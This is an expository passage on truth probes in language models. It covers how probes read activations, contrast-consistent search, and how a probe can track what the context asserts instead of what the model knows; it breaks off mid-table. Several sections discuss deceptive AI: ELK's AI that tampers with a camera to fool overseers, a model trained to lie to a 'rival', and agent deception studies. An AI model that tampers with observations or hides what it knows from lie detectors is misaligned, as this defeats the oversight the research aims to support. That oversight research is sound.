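# Separating what a language model represents as true from what its context asserts

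## What it means for a model to encode a claim as true

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything that comes before it. Training on a very large body of writing gives it stored knowledge, which consists of facts it can use even when the text it is reading doesn't mention them, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The model's context is all the text it has read up to the point of interest, such as a system prompt, a document or a conversation. The context can contradict this knowledge by labeling a true claim false or a false claim true. Researchers have examined models' internal states to learn whether a model's representation of truth follows its stored knowledge or its context.

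A model might read the sentence "The following statement is incorrect: Paris is the capital of France." The words before the colon are a falsity label, and the label is wrong. A method for reading the model's internal state should classify the claim as true if that state encodes what the model learned about Paris in training, and as false if it encodes what the text has just asserted. But the sentence as a whole is false because Paris is the capital of France, so the method could also return "false" at the final full stop even if the model represents the label as wrong. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the method reads and where it reads it.

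### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then processes each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the running vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

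The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) concentrates on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and, at each layer, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. A fifteen-token sentence therefore gives 480 vectors to choose from.

Information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the Paris sentence, the label comes first, so it can influence the vectors at "Paris" and "France". If the label came after the claim, it could not influence the claim's vectors.

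### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that takes one of these vectors and classifies the statement as true or false. It has no access to the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to the pattern classifiers that neuroscientists apply to fMRI data.

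To build a probe, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, run each one through the model, save the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, and fit a classifier to these vectors. They then test it on statements it did not train on, ideally about a different subject. If a linear classifier succeeds, true and false statements lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary in activation space. The truth direction is the direction along which the probe separates them.

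The simplest recipe is the mass-mean probe. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. The probe classifies a new activation x by subtracting the mean of the whole dataset and then computing σ(θ · x) on the result, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of 4,096, with equally many true statements averaging (3, 1) and false ones averaging (1, 1). Then θ is (2, 0) and the overall mean is (2, 1). A new statement at (2.8, 5) is at (0.8, 4) after subtracting the mean, so θ · x is 1.6 and the probe returns about 0.83, which counts as true. The large second coordinate doesn't affect the result, because true and false statements have the same average on it.

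Logistic regression, the usual alternative, searches for the weights w that make σ(w · x) best fit the known truth values. The two methods can give different directions when another feature overlaps with truth in activation space. Logistic regression then tilts its direction to cancel that feature, which improves classification but can pull the direction away from truth.

### Marks and Tegmark's datasets

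By 2023 several groups had trained truth probes, some without true/false labels. Contrast-consistent search, for example, looks for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely. Researchers disagreed about what the probes had found. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published probes with high accuracy on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained no negations. When they added sentences with "not", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

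Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with cleaner data. They generated short, uncontroversial statements from templates: cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, 1,980 comparisons of the form "x is larger than y" and as many with "smaller". They also negated the city and translation statements, and joined city statements with "and" and "or". The negations helped show whether a probe was detecting truth or how probable a sentence is. For example, France is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the sentence false. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest of the three Meta models they studied, truth and log probability correlated at 0.85 for plain city statements and at −0.63 for negated ones.

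In the two larger models, probes trained on one subject often worked on another. Probes trained only on number comparisons, in both the "larger" and "smaller" forms, classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, whichever training technique Marks and Tegmark used.

Two later papers give evidence on whether such a direction is real. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights and got scores between 0.50 and 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the trained weights every probe scored 1.0, so the structure comes from the model's training and not from the probe's. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested a classifier that saw only the words of each statement. After training on city statements and their negations, it scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, while Marks and Tegmark's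 probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" was much worse. The word-only classifier scored 0.00, since the same number words now indicate the opposite answer. The published probes scored 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.07 on the 13-billion one, little better than the word-only classifier.

The choice of layer matters for the same reason. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for plain city statements worked almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 the same probes sorted negated statements almost exactly backwards. A single direction worked for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. A label such as "incorrect" resembles a negation, so an early-layer probe could misread the Paris sentence because of the label, whatever the model knows about France. Some models also lack a consistent direction. When Bao and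 colleagues applied probes trained on affirmative statements to negated ones, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Marks and Tegmark deliberately excluded instructions and labels from their notion of truth. Their appendix gives the example of a model that outputs "Paris is in Egypt" when told to answer incorrectly, which they class as compliance and set aside. Their probes therefore show that a model can separate true statements from false ones when a statement stands alone, but do not show what happens when the surrounding text contradicts the statement.

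### Flagged false but encoded true

A readout is any method that uses a model's activations to classify a claim as true or false, and a truth probe is one kind. A claim is "flagged false but encoded true" when the context or a training document labels it false but a readout classifies it as true. The term covers two situations that call for opposite reactions.

The label in the Paris sentence is wrong, so a "true" reading would mean that the model kept its stored knowledge despite the label, which is a good result for anyone who wants to recover what a model knows. Suppose instead that a developer trains a model further on documents that state that Rome is the capital of France and correctly add that this claim is false. If the model learns the claim but not the warning, a readout will afterwards classify the claim as true, even though the label was right, because the training has damaged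 the model's knowledge. Developers can also implant a false claim on purpose, through synthetic document finetuning (further training on machine-written documents that treat the claim as true), and then correctly label it false in a prompt.

In the reverse case, "asserted true but encoded false", the context or the model's own output asserts a claim that a readout classifies as false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an instance, using the Jacobian lens as its readout. The lens maps a middle-layer activation to the words that activation would push the model towards saying. When an ordinary model's system prompt presented a false fact as true, words related to falsity appeared in the readout at a much higher level than when the prompt contained no fact.

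The table crosses a claim's real truth with the context's label. Its first four rows assume that the model learned the facts correctly.

| Claim | Context's label | Readout if it follows stored knowledge | Readout if it follows the context | Can the case tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: Paris is the capital of France | Correct | True | True | No |
| True: Paris is the capital of France | Incorrect | True (flagged false but encoded true) | False | Yes |
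| False: Rome is the capital of France | Correct | False (asserted true but encoded false) | True | Yes |
| False: Rome is the capital of France | Incorrect | False | False | No |
| False, but training has implanted it: Rome is the capital of France | Incorrect | True (flagged false but encoded true) | False | Yes |

Only the rows where the two readouts differ can show which source a probe follows. When a true claim is labeled "correct", a probe that returns "true" may be following either one. An experimenter could collect thousands of such cases and report near-perfect accuracy without knowing which. Bare false statements are slightly more informative because they are a weak form of the mirror case, as when the text asserts that Chicago is in Canada and the probe returns "false". But nothing else in the text supports the claim, so the context does little to push the probe toward "true".

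*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes two extremes for how a model could treat a premise that comes before the claim under test. The model could take the premise as true because the text asserts it, or it could ignore the assertion and rely on its own degree of belief in the premise. Real readouts also fall between these extremes. A probe returns a number, and a label might lower that number from 0.95 to 0.6. The claim would still count as encoded true, even though the label had changed the readout.

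The truth direction itself also shifts with context, so a lower probe score may not mean that the model has stopped representing the claim as true. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) subtracted the activations for a false completion from those for a true one, with and without relevant context, and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors. In all four models they tested, the vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle layers, but they never pointed in exactly the same direction. A probe trained on bare statements is therefore somewhat misaligned with the truth direction in text that includes a label.

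### Where the probe reads

Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which token to probe. They gave a model a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and then swapped in activations, one position and layer at a time, from an identical prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They looked for swaps that pushed the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Three groups of activations had this effect: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and those at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. They probed the activations at the full stop, which appeared to summarise the whole statement.

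In the Paris sentence, what a reading measures depends on the token chosen. The word "incorrect" comes before the claim, so a reading there cannot reflect the claim about Paris. The vector at the full stop can combine the claim, the label and the model's stored knowledge. If a question follows, the vector at the answer reflects the model's upcoming output, which an instruction can change without changing that stored knowledge.

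Researchers disagree about which token position to read, so two papers that report on "the truth direction" may well have measured different things. Schouten and colleagues read at the answer words "correct" and "incorrect". Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, supply a "Yes" or "No" and read at that token, which lets them see how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) takes the same reading at three places: the field in a customer's record that settles whether the customer is entitled to something, the end of the customer's question, and the first token of the reply. This allows a comparison of the model's state before and during a lie.

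*Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) describes two apparent findings that did not hold up under further checks. In the first, a Jacobian lens seemed to reveal a verdict that the model formed in its intermediate layers and then suppressed. But when the model was allowed to write another twelve tokens, it stated a verdict openly in 17 of 20 cases. The lens had picked up a word that would appear one token later. The second was a persistent hedge over false beliefs, which was just as strong when true beliefs were put into the same sentence template.

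### Why "encoded true" is weaker than "believed"

Saying that a model encodes a claim as true means that a stated readout, at a stated layer and token, classified the claim as true. Belief requires more than this. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representations by their standard of correctness, which is truth, so a belief is defective simply because it is false. A representation of what a document asserts does not have that standard, since it can be accurate even when the document's claim is false.

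Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, which a model can meet to varying degrees. The first is accuracy on facts the model ought to know. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model represents truth, because the true statements in any usable dataset are also the widely accepted ones. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" with their data. Another requirement is coherence, which means that the model's verdict on a claim should stay the same when the claim is rephrased, reverse when it is negated, and extend to combinations with "and" or "or".

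Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, and the evidence for this is mixed. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models and reported that common probing methods gave no reliable direction that transferred. They also found that truth and falsehood were not mirror images of each other in the activations. They built a probe with a third verdict, "neither", which a two-way probe cannot return.

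The last requirement, use, is that the model draw on the representation when it produces text. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding a truth direction to the activations of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B. The mass-mean direction from city statements and their negations moved the model's answers 85% of the way to those it gave for true statements. The logistic-regression direction from the same data moved them 33% of the way, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how much its direction affects the output. When the context labels a claim false, the model could encode the claim as true in every middle layer and still follow the label in all its answers.

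The gap between encoding and belief also makes the opposite result, where the probe classifies the Paris claim as false after the label, hard to interpret. The probe may have tracked something other than the model's belief, or the model may have changed its belief for the length of that context. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for such temporary updates based on what a model reads.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) depends on these distinctions. It is the problem of getting a model to report what it represents as true even when people can't trust its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond and might tamper with the camera. The footage would then look fine to a human, although the AI's own predictions would depend on the tampering.

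*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to another person with the intention that this person believe it. A truth probe used for lie detection can at most provide evidence about whether the speaker disbelieves the statement. It gives no information about the speaker's intention, which distinguishes a lie from a line in a play.

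## Theory: why a probe may read the context instead of the facts

Language models are trained to predict text, and a good deal of text is false, so it isn't obvious why they would separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

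They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were marked false, meaning they did not happen. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false in 0.044% of cases. The measured share was 0.09%, about twice that. This support is fairly indirect, because an event can be marked false when an article correctly reports that it did not happen.

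### A toy model that learns to encode truth

Ravfogel and colleagues built artificial data to remove cues such as writing style. Each training example has the form x y x′ y′, which is two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, the generator gives both subjects their correct attributes, and otherwise it picks both attributes at random.

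The model has to predict y′. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is give the correct attribute of x′ a probability of about ρ. If it checks whether y matches g(x), it can be almost certain of the correct attribute in true examples and spread its guess evenly in false ones. When there are many possible attributes, the check reduces the prediction loss by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

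bits per example. That is 0.72 bits if 80% of the examples are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

In the simplest version, a transformer with one layer, the check works by cancellation. A token that attends to both x and y receives the sum

ζ(x, y) = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y)

where e(·) is the vector for a subject, u(·) the vector for an attribute, g⁻¹(y) the subject to which y really belongs, and the α's and β's positive weights. Suppose all four weights are 1. If y is correct, the first two terms cancel, the last two cancel as well, and nothing is left. If y is wrong, all four terms remain and the squared length of the sum is 4. The model then rescales the whole vector to a standard length, so the other things it contains, including the prediction for x′, come out larger after a true pair. This makes the model more confident after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues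 proved that a linear classifier can separate true from false examples after the rescaling but not before it.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained every weight on data that were 99% true, the model learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even in false examples. A linear truth encoding appeared quite abruptly only after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the model became less confident of the correct attribute in false examples. When the training data contained no false examples, the model never developed the encoding. In small transformers trained on simple English sentences, they also saw memorisation come before the truth encoding.

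The encoding represents different things at different tokens. At y, it reflects whether a claim matches stored knowledge. At x′, the second claim is still incomplete, yet a probe can already classify the example, so it must be reading how truthful the earlier text was. It therefore seems that an encoding learned for prediction should respond to the surrounding text. A run of false sentences and a falsity label are both evidence that the next claim is false, so a model that predicts well should use both. The toy data can't show how far a label would move the readout for a claim that the model's stored knowledge supports, because they contain no labels and the two claims in an example are always either both true or both corrupted.

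The outputs of Llama-3-8B fit this inference. After two false sentences about which language a person speaks, the probability of the correct answer in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. But the theory also gives a reason to expect stored knowledge to survive a false context, since the check cannot work without the memorised fact. When Ravfogel and colleagues added three times the mass-mean truth direction to the activations at layer 11, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. The added vector was the same for every sentence, so the name of the right language must have come from the model. They think their mechanism is one route to a truth encoding, but probably not the only one.

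### Contrast-consistent search and its loss

If a model encodes both what it knows and what the context suggests, a probe could find either. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find the model's knowledge without labels, for use on questions that people can't answer reliably. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

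For each yes-no question they wrote one text that answers "Yes" (x⁺) and one that answers "No" (x⁻). They subtracted each group's average activation, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. Then they trained a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimise the average over all questions of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, pushes the two outputs to sum to 1. The second, the confidence loss, stops the probe from returning 0.5 for everything, which would give a loss of 0.25 per question.

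Now suppose each question follows a document that is wrong about two of three facts. Probe A tracks the truth, and probe B tracks the document's claims.

| Question | Document's answer | Probe A: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Probe B: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris the capital of France? | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Madrid the capital of Spain? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
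| Is Toronto the capital of Canada? | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the Paris question, A's loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0 and B's is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min{0, 1}² = 0. The probes disagree about Paris and Toronto, but the loss doesn't distinguish between them. If the model encoded truth a little less sharply than the document's answers, so that A returned 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0, A's loss on those questions would be 0.04 and CCS would favour B.

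In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can give zero CCS loss: for any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of zero. They also proved, for a symmetrised version of the loss, that for any CCS probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss. These proofs show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can use only features that the activations encode linearly, so what CCS finds in practice depends on which of those features is most prominent. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent one, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge.

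### Probes that found Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using prompts about the sentiment of movie reviews. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, many CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by that word, and accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review before the model answered. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

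In another experiment, on classifying texts by topic, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. It only showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers on texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values. Two simpler unsupervised methods stayed accurate, so the failure isn't inevitable.

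It is also uncertain whether the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that, where she states her opinion, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in it matches the one at the end of the prompt. The activations also still reflected the review's sentiment, which appeared in a plot as a smaller division within the two groups formed by Alice's opinion.

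Burns and colleagues had some evidence that their probe, CCS, does not just read the context. They put wrongly answered questions in front of their prompts, which lowered the accuracy of the question-answering model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe was evidently not copying the model's output. But CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so a probe that perfectly tracked the wrong answers suggested by the prefix would have scored 100%. CCS is also unstable. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) ran it from 30 random starts on nine datasets and found that it did not reliably reach a good solution on all of them.

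Collin Burns has argued that a model probably contains only a few features with the logical structure of truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs could satisfy the same consistency conditions.

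### Truth and common belief

Labels would settle the Paris question in the table, since a probe that followed the document would contradict the label. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argued that labels still can't separate truth from many other properties. Researchers can label only statements that are beyond dispute, which rules out claims like "France is hexagonal". Among the remaining statements, truth coincides almost completely with properties such as "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". A probe for any of these would score well. If some labels repeat a popular misconception, a probe for common belief would score better than a probe for truth.

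Ravfogel and colleagues' theory has the same ambiguity. It explains an encoding of what people usually write as well as it explains an encoding of truth, because "true" in their data means the attribute that most often follows a subject. Marks and Tegmark's negated statements can reveal that a probe tracks probable wording, but not that it tracks whether most writers would agree with a statement, because negation reverses that agreement just as it reverses truth.

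Levinstein and Herrmann extended the argument to CCS. For any property P of a statement x,

Pr(x ∧ P) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P) = 1

so the laws of probability alone cannot single out truth. Their example of "true and commonly believed" is weaker than it looks, though, if the probe applies the same property to a statement and its negation. An unpopular truth would get 0 and its negation would also get 0, which costs a full point of consistency loss. "Believed by most people" is the more serious rival, since it passes wherever most people take a side.

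In their own test of CCS on LLaMA-30B, the probes reached very low losses but accuracies of only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", even though subtracting the averages should have prevented this.

Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an empirical question whether a given model tracks truth, and they do not conclude that models lack a representation of it. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict words cannot track truth, because tracking truth may help it predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with evolution, which favoured reproduction and still produced humans who track the truth in some domains.

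### A reporter that simulates a human

In the diamond scenario, Christiano and colleagues train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the AI's internal state. People can label only the cases they understand, and two different reporters can fit those labels. A direct translator expresses the AI's internal information about the room in human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If people label the training cases correctly, both reporters fit the labels perfectly and have the same loss. If people make mistakes, the simulator has lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes. When a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way nobody could notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

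For a language model, a document can take the place of the video. A probe trained only on reliable documents might learn to detect either whether the model's knowledge supports a claim or whether a trusting reader of the document would accept it. A trusting reader who saw the Paris sentence with its wrong label would conclude that Paris is not the capital.

Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies and found a counterexample to each. The person who did the tampering could provide the labels, so that an ordinary onlooker's conclusion would sometimes be wrong. But the reporter could then simulate a more thorough onlooker. A penalty on complexity might favour the translator, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But translation becomes more complex as the AI's concepts move away from human ones, while the complexity of simulating a human stays the same.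 They were more hopeful about penalising computation, which might work if the training questions are hard enough that simulation takes a lot of computation. They also proposed comparing answers across many situations to catch a reporter that reveals tampering only where a person could see it, but a reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses rewarding answers that vary with the AI's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among explanations compatible with the video.

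These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if it fails in any plausible scenario, however unlikely, so their counterexamples don't show which reporter would result from training. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides some encouraging evidence. Its middle-layer probes, trained on cases where a model answered truthfully, mostly kept tracking the truth in cases where the model had learned to answer falsely.

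### Training probes where truth and context disagree

A researcher who has labels can remove some of the ambiguity by including cases where the competing features differ. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested this with a game. A system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report the true value to an ally and the opposite to a rival. In ally cases, the true value and the prescribed answer always match, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so a probe trained only on these cases could be tracking either one. In rival cases, the two are always opposite.

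The scores are AUROCs, which measure how often a probe ranks a random case with the value 1 above a random case with the value 0. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered falsely in every rival case tested. At the final layer, probes trained on ally cases averaged 0.006 on rival cases. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score was not evidence that the model had hidden or lost the truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were both perfect on ally cases scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival cases, so good results in truthful contexts did not show which feature a probe would track elsewhere.

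The probes trained on both kinds of case also had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. More importantly for stored knowledge, the prompt states the secret value, and the probe may have read a copy of it. The game separates what the context states from what the task tells the model to answer. To separate stored knowledge from context, the training data would need facts the model already knows, with correct and incorrect labels attached to both true and false claims.

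Even then, the data would rule out only the alternatives that someone had thought to separate from truth. A probe trained this way could not succeed by following the labels, but it could still follow common belief wherever the people who supply the truth values share it. Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody has a well-defined procedure for determining what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows, and that reliable labels are hardest to get for a system that knows things people do not.

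## Controlled prompts: labelling a premise correct or incorrect

The simplest way to tell a model that a claim is false is to add "not" to the sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that early truth probes failed on such sentences, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered a geometric explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane in activation space. One direction in this plane, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The other, t_P, depends on the statement's polarity, pointing from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

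A little algebra shows why the early probes failed. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

τ t_G + τp t_P

A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, while negated statements separate along t_G − t_P. The probe's success on negated statements depends on the product of the two:

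(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe works on negated statements only where t_G is longer than t_P. If they have equal lengths, it does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the product is negative and the probe sorts negated statements backwards.

This fits the results of Poulis and colleagues, whose early-layer probes sorted negated statements backwards. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane is a temporary stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

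Bürger and colleagues also used the two directions to build a lie detector, trained on short affirmative and negated statements. It classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. The online summary of *Truth is universal* adds a test on scenarios in which a model lies after reading some preliminary context. The detector was right in 95% of these cases, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. A probe trained on bare statements can therefore classify a claim as false even when the context has led the model to assert it. But the model itself makes the false claim in these scenarios, so they don't test what happens when the context labels a claim correct or incorrect.

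A reader of the summary asked whether t_G might be a mixture of simpler features, in which case it could fail in a new setting such as French text. One of the paper's authors replied that they could not rule this out. The direction had also worked on new topics, new kinds of statement and different final punctuation, but nobody can test every change of setting. The summary lists longer contexts among the problems still to solve.

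### A label on one statement, a reading at another

Unlike adding "not", which changes the claim, labelling a claim false leaves its wording intact. This makes a reading of the model's activations at the end of the sentence ambiguous, as in the Paris example. Schouten and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by labelling one statement and reading the activations at another statement whose truth depends on the first.

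Each prompt in the first dataset, EntailmentBank, contains a school science question, then some premises, each marked "correct" or "incorrect", and then a hypothesis about the answer. One question asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there. Together they support the hypothesis that the answer is December and contradict the hypothesis that it is June. Such premises are ordinary facts that the model has probably learned, so the label "incorrect" is wrong for them.

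Schouten and colleagues chose "is incorrect" over "not" because inserting "not" denies only part of a sentence. "Four children are not playing in some water" still implies that there are four children, whereas marking the whole description "incorrect" allows for a different number, such as three.

They took the activation at the full stop after the hypothesis. Every hypothesis appeared in two versions, one ending in "correct" (h⁺) and one in "incorrect" (h⁻), which they combined into a single probability:

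p(h) = ½ [p(h⁺) + 1 − p(h⁻)]

If the probe returns 0.7 for the first version and 0.2 for the second, the hypothesis gets a combined probability of 0.75. Combining the readings this way also cancels out any effect of the label's wording that shifts both equally. For example, if the word "incorrect" in a premise lowers every later reading by 0.1, both versions fall by 0.1 and the combined probability stays at 0.75.

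The four models were Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b, OLMo-7b, and a version of OLMo-7b with instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests. The probes were logistic regression, mass-mean, CCS and a more stable variant of CCS. Schouten and colleagues trained each kind of probe twice, once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses that followed premises marked "correct", so no probe saw a premise marked "incorrect" during training.

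### The premise effect and the two error scores

The premise effect is the change that an affirmed premise makes to the hypothesis:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

where q⁺ is the premise marked "correct" and p(h) is the probability of the hypothesis on its own. The same premise marked "incorrect" is q⁻. What matters for a falsity label is how much of the premise effect remains after the switch from q⁺ to q⁻, which is the ratio

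r = [p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE

Schouten and colleagues do not name this ratio, but two of their error scores depend only on it. E3 equals r when r is positive and 0 otherwise. It measures failure to accept the label. A model that takes the context as truthful should treat a premise marked "incorrect" as false, so the premise should stop supporting the hypothesis or begin to count against it. E4 equals |r − 1| and measures failure to rely on the model's own view of the premise. A model that relies on its own view should give the hypothesis the same probability whichever label the premise carries.

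| Effect of marking the premise "incorrect" | r | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the premise counts as much as before | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Removes two-thirds of the premise effect | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Cancels the premise effect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fully reverses the premise effect | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes the premise effect half as large again | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

E3 and E4 always sum to at least 1, so they can't both be zero. Schouten and colleagues regard a low E3 and a low E4 as two equally valid ways to judge truth. A sum well above 1 is harder to justify. It means either that the label has reversed the premise's effect, which is reasonable for a model that accepts labels, or that a denied premise supports the hypothesis more than an affirmed one does, which is unreasonable under either way of judging truth.

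In the paper's notation, the ideal behind E4 is a model that uses its own view of the premise, summing over the cases where the premise is true and where it is false. By the laws of probability, this sum equals the model's prior belief in the hypothesis, so a perfect reasoner of this kind would not respond to the premise at all. A real model might still respond, because the premise could lead it to consider a relevant fact that it knew but had not used.

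### What remains after "incorrect"

For Llama2-7b, the logistic probe trained without premises was most accurate at layer 16. Its average probability was 0.50 for hypotheses on their own. For hypotheses that follow from their premises, the average rose by 0.28 to 0.78 when the premises were marked "correct", and by 0.09 to 0.59 when the same premises were marked "incorrect". So about a third of the premise effect appears to remain despite the "incorrect" label. The share is nearly the same for contradicted hypotheses, whose average fell to 0.24 with premises marked "correct" and to 0.41 with premises marked "incorrect".

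The share varies considerably across probes and models. The table gives the figures for supported hypotheses at each probe's most accurate layer.

| Model and probe | Layer | Alone | Premises "correct" | Premises "incorrect" | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b, logistic, trained without premises | 16 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
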